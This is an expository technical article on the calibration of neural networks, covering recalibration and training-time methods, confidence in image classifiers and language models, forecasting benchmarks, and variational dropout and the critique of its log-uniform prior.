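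In 20 multi-class image experiments, the best method was a form of matrix scaling with penalties adapted to the number of classes and validation examples. It beat close to 95% of its competitors on average, while the uncorrected networks beat fewer than 20%. Across all the multi-class benchmarks, matrix scaling without those penalties was barely better than a single temperature, even though it has the same number of parameters as the best method. The 2017 finding that simple corrections work best was therefore partly due to overfitting in the more flexible methods.

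Ranking the methods by ECE would have been misleading. Methods that sort predictions into bins and replace each one with its bin's accuracy did well on ECE, but they often made the Brier score worse than no correction did, because they discard differences within a bin. On two-class tabular data, though, where the models were mostly classical ones such as decision trees, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities.

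### Changing the training itself

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1 in the two-class example, the training loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2 and rises beyond it, so the weights stop growing. The resulting confidence matches accuracy here only because test accuracy is also 90%. If test accuracy were 98%, the same targets would make the network underconfident. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p = 0.9$ contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so raising its confidence further reduces the loss by much less.

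Morosini and colleagues argue that a large margin on a training image is of little use if a tiny change to the image destroys it, because test images are never exact copies. Their training loss, CalMO, targets margins directly by adding two penalties to NLL. The first penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for a slightly altered copy designed to fool the network, and the second penalises margins that change steeply with the pixels. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, the algorithms that turn slopes into weight updates. With Muon, which evens out the size of the updates in different directions, CalMO reduced test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. Muon had the most room for improvement because it had produced unusually large training margins.

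The other three optimisers also improved with the new loss, but one of them, SAM, was already well calibrated with ordinary NLL. SAM, which looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss, had an ECE of 0.020 and an accuracy of 85.0% with NLL. Changing the optimiser did about as much for calibration as changing the loss. All the runs were short, and the accuracies are well below the 95% that an 18-layer ResNet reached on the same images in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. The gains may be smaller in fully trained networks.

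Training for calibration may be wasted effort if temperature scaling can correct the network afterwards. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to the training loss improved calibration before such a correction but not after it. They recommend that training focus on the information the outputs carry about the right answer, which recalibration cannot add. They call the shortfall in this information refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. In their 18-layer ResNet, calibration error and refinement error reached their lowest points at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimized neither. They propose computing the best temperature after every epoch, keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and then applying that temperature. In repeated runs of two image networks on three datasets, this generally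 gave a lower test NLL than choosing the epoch by raw validation loss and scaling afterwards. The results were less clear on small tabular datasets.

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, take the opposite view and train the correction together with the network. The correction, a temperature or a matrix, becomes part of the model and learns from the same data and loss, but with a smaller step size than the rest. In the simplest version, the existing last layer serves as the correction, so training changes only in that this layer learns more slowly. They compared the method with others on a 101-layer ResNet, using three datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

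| Test NLL (accuracy) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.32 (95.8%) | 0.64 (90.5%) | 2.98 (65.0%) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.19 (95.8%) | 0.38 (90.5%) | 1.78 (65.0%) |
| Label smoothing | 0.23 (96.0%) | 0.43 (90.1%) | 1.58 (65.8%) |
| Slower last layer | 0.16 (95.8%) | 0.38 (89.9%) | 1.08 (70.5%) |

Slowing the last layer gave the best result on CIFAR-100 by a wide margin, but it also made the network more accurate, which lowers NLL by itself. The baseline was not strong either, since Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network classified about 73% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly in 2017. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was nearly the same, the method only tied with a single temperature. Its main advantage may be convenience, since it needs no held-out data for a separate correction. Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained a network to recognise 40 facial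 attributes at once, which would otherwise need 40 separate temperatures. Slowing the last layer lowered the average NLL from 0.23 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8%, while the 40 temperatures left NLL at 0.24.

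## Calibration in newer image networks and language models

Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that modern networks are poorly calibrated, "unlike those from a decade ago". Researchers have since measured much larger image networks and language models, and calibration has not worsened with each generation, as it should have if growing size and accuracy were causing the problem.

### Image networks after 2017

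Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design built in several sizes. Their main comparison put seven families on ImageNet:

- AlexNet, an early convolutional network
- BiT, a ResNet pretrained on large labelled collections
- ResNeXt-WSL, which learned from hashtags on billions of social media images
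- SimCLR, a ResNet pretrained without labels
- CLIP, which learned from images paired with text
- Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies a design from language processing to images
- MLP-Mixer, which also does without convolutions

BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks of 2017. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy.

Fitting a temperature to each model removed its average over- or underconfidence and made the differences between families clearer. In every family except ResNeXt-WSL, larger versions had somewhat higher ECE but made fewer errors, so a weak form of the 2017 finding about size held. But size could not explain the differences between families, because ViT was better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy, and no size of BiT closed the gap.

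The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the differences in calibration either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small version had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Pretraining for longer made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

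They found that size and pretraining did not fully explain the differences in calibration, and suggested that architecture is a major determinant. But the model families also differ in how their designers trained them, so the comparison does not isolate architecture.

"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" gives two further reasons for rejecting the rule that bigger or more accurate networks are worse calibrated. On photographs altered by blur, pixelation and similar damage, the effect of size reversed in most model families, and the larger models kept their calibration better. Whether the rule holds also depends on the number of bins used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). The more accurate BiT models had higher ECE with few bins but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight images each, because sampling noise inflates ECE most for the less accurate models.

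The differences in calibration were also small next to the differences in accuracy. One BiT model's error rate was eight percentage points lower than another's, while its ECE was only 0.009 higher. Minderer and colleagues calculated the total penalty for using each model when it could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total at every rate of declining up to 70%.

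*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer image networks tended to be *under*confident. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, had 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an ECE of 0.094, while a ViT had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038, so higher accuracy again came with worse calibration. Label smoothing may be one cause of the underconfidence, since it has that effect when a network's accuracy exceeds its softened targets.

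*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for why only some classifiers are overconfident. Developers of image classifiers care mostly about the error rate, so they often keep training while the test loss rises, as in the 4,000-epoch run described earlier. Developers of language models watch the validation loss and stop before it rises.

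### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by minimising NLL. They then post-train it to follow instructions, produce responses that people prefer, or solve problems.

Suppose someone asks such a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. Its confidence could mean any of these:

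- **Next-token probability.** The model might give 0.6 to "George" as the first token and 0.3 to "It", which could begin "It was George Eliot". Neither number is the probability of the answer.
- **Answer-level confidence.** If 40 of 50 sampled responses name George Eliot in any wording, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.8.
- **Stated confidence.** The model might write that it is 95% sure. Those words are more generated text, and nothing forces them to agree with the 0.8.

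The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability a model gives that letter is also its confidence in the answer. Early tests relied on this. In the best-known comparison, from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Even so, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

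### Why pretraining can calibrate answers

Predicting the next token is classification with the whole vocabulary as the classes. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.7 in contexts where it comes next 60% of the time, the expected NLL, counting only whether that token appears, is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut it to 0.673. Training that minimises NLL on fresh text should reduce such errors, which is why pretrained models tend to have calibrated next-token probabilities.

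It is less obvious that whole answers should be calibrated, since no part of the loss refers to them. Nakkiran and colleagues proved a link. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its most likely answer to a question $x$, and consider changing the probability of every response $z$ as follows:

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\; e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ gives the most likely answer}]}$$

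The function $\tau$ sets how far to raise or lower that answer at each level of confidence. By the theorem, answer-level confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no choice of $\tau$ between −1 and 1 lowers the expected loss. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 60% of the time, setting $\tau(0.7)$ to −0.44 lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long calculation, where the model has to work through the steps to reach an answer.

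Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, sampled 50 responses to each question, and grouped the responses by meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

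On mathematics, letting a pretrained model reason in writing before answering made its answer-level confidence too low. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was lower than its accuracy. In a further test, models received a small add-on trained to predict their own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models that could learn to do this were also better calibrated.

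The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for questions based on common misconceptions.

### How rewards change confidence

Many forms of post-training replace NLL with a reward for each complete response. The reward may reflect which of two responses a person prefers, or whether the final answer is right. Neither reward is a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities.

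Suppose that, on a set of questions, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model gives A in 60% of its samples and B in the rest, so it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives A is right 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for each right answer therefore favours always giving A, which means an answer-level confidence of 100% on questions where the accuracy is 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes how reward training tends to concentrate a model's probability on single outputs.

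Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effect of rewards from that of post-training in general by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned with NLL on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A third version, fine-tuned the same way and then trained on human preferences, was significantly miscalibrated.

A small model fine-tuned with NLL may even be better calibrated than a much stronger general model. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested models on judging research. With its written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 had an average ECE of 0.626, measured from token probabilities. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, had an ECE of 0.096 in management.

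Training a model with rewards for correct answers also raises its confidence. When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, the model's average confidence on competition mathematics rose steadily, and its calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

Stated confidence has a problem of its own, because a reward that checks only the answer gives the stated number no direct training at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed scoring both. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

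$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average with a stated confidence of 0.6, but only 0.2 with a stated confidence of 1.

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This would not be true of every proper score. If a log score replaced the Brier score, the same 60% answer would average −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get 0.

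Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some or all of those paragraphs from many of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets. In one comparison, they added a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE |
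|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When a model was trained with a reward for right answers alone, its ECE equaled its error rate in both tests (0.37 at 63.0% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9%). A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same figures. The trained model's stated confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. On similar questions, its ECE was still lower than the pretrained model's, but only because it was right more often.

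The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the ECE was still 0.21, which is large. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary reward-trained model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on similar questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

Later work found practical difficulties with such rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed that poorly designed rewards can reduce accuracy, mainly on harder questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models keep stating the same few confidence values throughout training, so they rarely produce others that might earn a higher reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the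 probabilities of two dedicated tokens instead of sampling a number as text. Training can then adjust those probabilities directly, as in an ordinary classifier.

### Stated confidence in current models

Measurements from 2026 show that a model can be close to calibrated on one task and far off on another, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real. Among models whose answers were collected in June, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. The gap was 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, while the average confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 5.7 points below its accuracy. A gap near zero shows only that confidence matches accuracy on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was just 8.5 points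 more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. On the standard version of the questions, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 83% were right.

The gap was far wider on open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed five problems with faulty statements and eight that already had solutions, including two whose solutions the model found while compiling the list. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513. A forecast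 of 50% for every problem would have had a better Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.351.

The forecasts were somewhat informative, since the model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, but only five of the other 70. Its probabilities may have been inflated because it was required to list 100 problems with at least even odds. Resolving nine open conjectures is also remarkable, and there was no earlier record for judging how likely success was.

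Models generally seem to be more overconfident on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before they began. Every model was overconfident on both benchmarks. The gap between estimated and actual success rates was smallest for GLM-5.2, at 13 and 15 percentage points, and largest for the much smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, at 38 and 41. All the models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell by more.

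However, hard questions do not make every model overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to name the author of a story, paper, review or online comment.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Wrong answers given with 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
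| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | 5.1% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on average, and the other four models were overconfident. Calibration varied more across the five models on this one task than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol between portraits and ordinary questions.

The choice of questions can itself produce overconfidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, and contributors could submit only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly. Those models were therefore bound to score poorly, and their calibration errors exceeded 80 percentage points. Accuracy and calibration have both improved over time, but the most accurate model on the later leaderboard answers 54.8% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 39 points, while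 the runner-up answers 46.5% correctly with an error of 20.

Some benchmarks treat a low Brier score as good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models by Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. But such guessing is perfectly calibrated, so a model that scores worse than 0.1875 isn't necessarily worse calibrated than one that scores better.

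Accuracy explains much of the leaders' result. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Its actual confidences improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's actual confidences improved on that by 0.103. On this evidence, from one person, the volunteer was much better than Gemini at judging which answers to trust.

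### Forecasting real events

In forecasting tournaments, the answers do not exist yet when the model responds, so it cannot have seen them in training, as it might have with a fixed question set. But tournaments usually report only an overall score, which depends on both knowledge and calibration.

Language models have caught up with expert forecasters on such scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. By 2026 the institute judged, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems had probably drawn level. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team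 of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

A tie on these scores doesn't establish that the bots are as well calibrated as the professionals. Some of the bots' calibration may also come from prediction markets, because entrants on part of ForecastBench see the current market price, which is itself a probability forecast. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could match the market's score by copying the price, even if it couldn't judge its own uncertainty.

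### Which claim survives

The evidence suggests that deep networks tend to be calibrated on data like their training data if training minimises NLL and stops before the held-out loss rises. They tend to lose that calibration if training continues past that point or optimises a reward that is not a proper score. The evidence does not support the broader claims that deep networks are poorly calibrated as a class or that their calibration worsens as they grow. Stated confidence needs separate testing on each kind of task, because even a reward designed to calibrate it left large errors on unfamiliar questions.

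## Variational dropout: learning how much noise the weights should carry

Much of the overconfidence described so far comes from overfitting, and a common way to reduce overfitting is to add random noise during training. Variational dropout treats that noise as a probability distribution over the network's weights and learns the amount of noise from the data. If this interpretation is right, a training technique that needs little computation also gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

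### Dropout as a guard against overfitting

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. At every training step, it switches off each unit in a layer with a probability $p$, called the dropout rate. The original recommendation was a rate of 0.2 for the input layer and 0.5 for the layers between input and output (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). After training, all the units stay on, and multiplying their outputs by $1-p$ keeps the average signal the same as during training.

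Because dropout may switch off any unit, training favours units that are useful without relying on particular others. In the earlier example, a large network used the time of an appointment to single out the one healthy patient. Dropout makes this kind of memorising harder, because it fails whenever one of the units it depends on is off. Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as an approximate average over many smaller networks, since a layer of $N$ units has $2^N$ possible subsets.

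An equivalent version does the rescaling during training. It multiplies each unit's output by 0 with probability $p$ and by $1/(1-p)$ otherwise, so the multiplier has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. At a rate of 0.2, for example, the multiplier is either 0 or 1.25 and its variance is 0.25. Nitish Srivastava and colleagues found in 2014 that normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance works as well or better. This is Gaussian dropout, and its multiplier is

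$$\xi \sim N(1, \alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

### From noisy inputs to uncertain weights

A unit with inputs $a_i$ and weights $\theta_i$ computes the sum of $a_i\theta_i$ before applying any further function. Gaussian dropout multiplies each input by its own noise, but the noise can just as well go with the weight:

$$b = \sum_i (a_i \xi_i)\,\theta_i = \sum_i a_i\,(\xi_i\theta_i) = \sum_i a_i w_i, \qquad w_i \sim N(\theta_i,\ \alpha\theta_i^2)$$

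*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) proposed treating this distribution over $w_i$ as an approximate posterior. On this reading, each weight in a network trained with Gaussian dropout has a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction of its mean. At $\alpha = 0.25$ that fraction is one half, whether the mean is 0.01 or 10.

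The equivalence is exact for a single unit. When several units share an input, dropout multiplies all the weights leaving that input by the same random number, so their noise is correlated. Kingma and colleagues studied this correlated version and a simpler one with independent noise on each weight.

### Drawing outputs instead of weights

Training estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at a time. The simplest way to train with random weights is to draw one set of weights for the whole batch. An unusual draw then affects every example in the batch, and averaging over the examples doesn't remove the error. With $N$ training examples, batches of $M$, and $L_i$ for the log-likelihood of one example, the variance of the estimated total is

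$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\,\text{Var}[L_i] + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{Cov}[L_i, L_j]\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, but the second hardly changes. In a batch of 1,000, a covariance that is only 1% of the variance contributes ten times as much as the first term.

Drawing separate weights for each example removes the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units then needs a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues avoided this cost with the local reparameterisation trick. The weights affect the loss only through the units' outputs, and a weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. One can therefore compute the distribution of each output and draw from that:

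$$b \sim N\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\theta_i,\ \ \alpha\sum_i a_i^2\theta_i^2\Bigr)$$

A unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and $\alpha = 0.25$ has a mean output of 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5. The variance is 0.25 × (1² × 0.5² + 2² × 1²) = 1.06, so the standard deviation is 1.03. The output can then be sampled as $-1.5 + 1.03\,\zeta$, which takes one random number $\zeta$ from a standard normal distribution instead of one random number per weight. The full layer needs a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million.

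Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the slope estimates in the top layer of a network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used independent weight noise and batches of 1,000.

| What training draws at random | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| Separate weights for each example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
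| Outputs (local reparameterisation) | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| Nothing (no dropout noise) | 2,800 | 59 |

An epoch took 1,635 seconds with separate weights for each example and 7.4 seconds with the trick, which is about 220 times faster. But the usual practice is to draw one set of weights per batch, which also avoids most of that computation. The trick's main advantage over this practice is lower variance.

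### Why the prior has to be log-uniform

Ordinary Gaussian dropout keeps $\alpha$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average log-likelihood. The ELBO also subtracts a penalty, the KL divergence from the prior, so this training maximises an ELBO only if the penalty doesn't depend on $\theta$.

That requirement determines the prior. Write a weight as $w = \theta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Multiplying a random variable by $\theta$ adds $\log|\theta|$ to its entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out it is, so the penalty with its sign reversed is

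$$-\text{KL} = H(\varepsilon) + \log|\theta| + \mathbb{E}[\log p(\theta\varepsilon)]$$

$\theta$ disappears only if the last term contributes $-\log|\theta|$. It does if $p(w)$ is proportional to $1/|w|$, because then $\log p(\theta\varepsilon) = -\log|\theta| - \log|\varepsilon|$ plus a constant. Kingma and colleagues found that no other prior has this property. A standard normal prior, by contrast, gives a penalty that contains $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2(1+\alpha)$ and so discourages large weights.

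A prior proportional to $1/|w|$ is log-uniform, so a weight's magnitude is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Kingma and colleagues linked this prior to the way computers store numbers, as a few significant digits and an exponent. Under this prior, the penalty limits how many significant digits each weight carries but not how large the weight is.

### Learning the noise level

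Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but if $\alpha$ is fixed, the output variance of the unit in the example stays at 1.06 whether it is trained on ten examples or ten million, unless its weights change. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) makes the same point about ordinary dropout: with a fixed rate, a network can become more certain only by making its weights smaller, which also changes how well it fits the data.

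Variational dropout learns the noise level $\alpha$. Reducing the noise usually raises the average log-likelihood but also increases the penalty. Under the log-uniform prior, the penalty is defined only up to an additive constant, so the values below set it to zero at infinite noise.

| $\alpha$ | Equivalent dropout rate | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Penalty per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
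| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 50% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 447% | 0.02 |

Kingma and colleagues pointed out that $\alpha$ could be learned for a whole layer, for each unit or for each weight. If a weight has its own $\alpha$, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.01 raises the penalty by 1.77, so the change is worthwhile only if the log-likelihood of the training set, averaged over the noise, rises by more than that. The log-likelihood is a sum over examples and the penalty is not, so more data should lead to a smaller $\alpha$.

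They also capped $\alpha$ at 1, which corresponds to a dropout rate of 0.5. Without the cap, $\alpha$ could grow very large during training, and the gradient estimates then became so noisy that it was hard to bring back down. Their formula for the penalty was also accurate only for $\alpha$ up to 1.

### Error rates in the 2015 experiments

Kingma and colleagues compared variational dropout with ordinary dropout and with Gaussian dropout at fixed rates. They used networks with three hidden layers of various sizes on MNIST, and networks with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones on CIFAR-10. In every condition, learned rates gave a classification error equal to or lower than that of fixed rates. The gain was largest for small networks. The recommended rates add so much noise to these networks that they cannot fit the data, and variational dropout learned much lower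 rates for them.

The version with the lowest error used correlated noise and divided the penalty by 3. Maximising the log-likelihood minus a third of the penalty is the same as maximising three times the log-likelihood minus the full penalty, which would be correct if the training set contained three independent copies of every example. This version therefore learned its noise as if it had three times as much data as it did, which is a poor basis for estimating uncertainty. Kingma and colleagues reduced the penalty because doing so seemed to prevent underfitting.

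The main experiments measured speed, classification error and the variance of the slope estimates. None of these shows whether the network's probabilities match its accuracy.

### Removing weights instead of measuring doubt

The best-known later use of variational dropout is removing weights from a network, which has little to do with uncertainty. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, gave each weight its own $\alpha$ and removed the cap on its value. A weight with a very large $\alpha$ is almost pure noise, equivalent to a connection that dropout nearly always switches off, so deleting it should do no harm.

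Molchanov and colleagues first had to make large values of $\alpha$ trainable. In the original form, $w = \theta(1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon)$, the slope of $w$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 100$ this slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is close to random. They wrote the same weight as $w = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ and learned $\sigma$ directly, which makes the slope exactly 1. They also derived a formula for the penalty that is accurate at every noise level.

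Most weights then turned out to be unnecessary. An unnecessary weight's $\alpha$ grows while its mean and noise both shrink towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues deleted every weight whose $\log\alpha$ was above 3, equivalent to a dropout rate above 0.95. A version of LeNet kept one weight in 280, and its error on MNIST fell from 0.80% to 0.75%. A fully connected network kept one in 68, and its error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 13 convolutional layers kept one weight in 48 with no change in its 7.3% error. Training a large network this way from scratch worked less well because many weights vanished before training had made them useful, but starting from a trained network avoided this.

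Molchanov and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels, but sparse variational dropout removed every weight, so the network gave the same prediction for every image. This is the right result, since the images contain no information about the labels. However, a network that had already memorised the labels could retain them when it continued training with variational dropout, even though a network with no weights left would have scored better on the training objective.

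*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covers variational dropout among other pruning methods. Success at pruning shows that the noise levels identify weights the network can do without, but not that the noise on the remaining weights is the right size.

### The missing posterior

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani argued that the noise cannot be an approximate posterior, because the model has no posterior to approximate. They set out the objection in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) and developed it in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018). The argument has four steps:

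1. The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that no constant makes its total probability equal to 1. The area under $1/|w|$ between a small number $s$ and 1 is $\log(1/s)$, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. The area above 1 is infinite too.
2. The likelihood is continuous and greater than zero at $w = 0$ for at least one weight. Setting a weight to zero removes one connection, and a typical network without that connection still gives the observed labels some probability.
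3. By continuity, the likelihood therefore stays above some positive number $r$ in a small interval around zero. The prior times the likelihood is at least $Cr/|w|$ there, where $C$ is the prior's constant, so the area under it is infinite.
4. Bayes' rule divides by the total area, $p(D)$. Since that is infinite, the division doesn't produce a probability distribution.

Statisticians routinely use some improper priors, because the likelihood can fall quickly enough where the prior is infinite to leave a finite total. Step 2 rules this out here, and it holds for the usual activation functions with either normal or categorical outputs.

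The ELBO loses its meaning as well, since there is no posterior for the approximation to approach as the bound rises.

An obvious reply is to cut the prior off at some very small and very large values, which any computer does anyway. This makes it a proper distribution, but the conclusions then depend on the cutoffs. Hron and colleagues worked through a logistic regression with one weight and a single observation, a positive outcome at $x = 1$. From their formula, the posterior mean of the weight is:

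| Allowed size of the weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 10.7 |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 72 |

Every row uses the same data. Hron and colleagues showed that other ways of widening the range make the mean approach zero or any chosen positive number. A user could defend a particular range as a real prior belief but would have to justify it, and the range of numbers a computer can store is hardly a belief about the weights.

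The proof seems decisive against the log-uniform prior. It removes the theoretical reason to expect the learned noise to match the network's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that variational dropout predicts badly or that its probabilities are miscalibrated.

### Distributions confined to a line

Hron and colleagues also objected to the correlated version for a reason that would apply even with a proper prior. Suppose one input feeds two units, with weights of 0.5 and −1. Correlated noise multiplies both by the same random number $s$, giving $0.5s$ and $-s$. The second weight is always −2 times the first, so every possible pair lies on a single line.

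A prior with a density over the whole plane gives that line zero probability, because a line has no area. The KL divergence is defined only if the approximation gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under the prior. Here the approximation puts all its probability on the line, so the KL penalty is undefined for every choice of weights. This objection applies to the version that had the lowest error in 2015.

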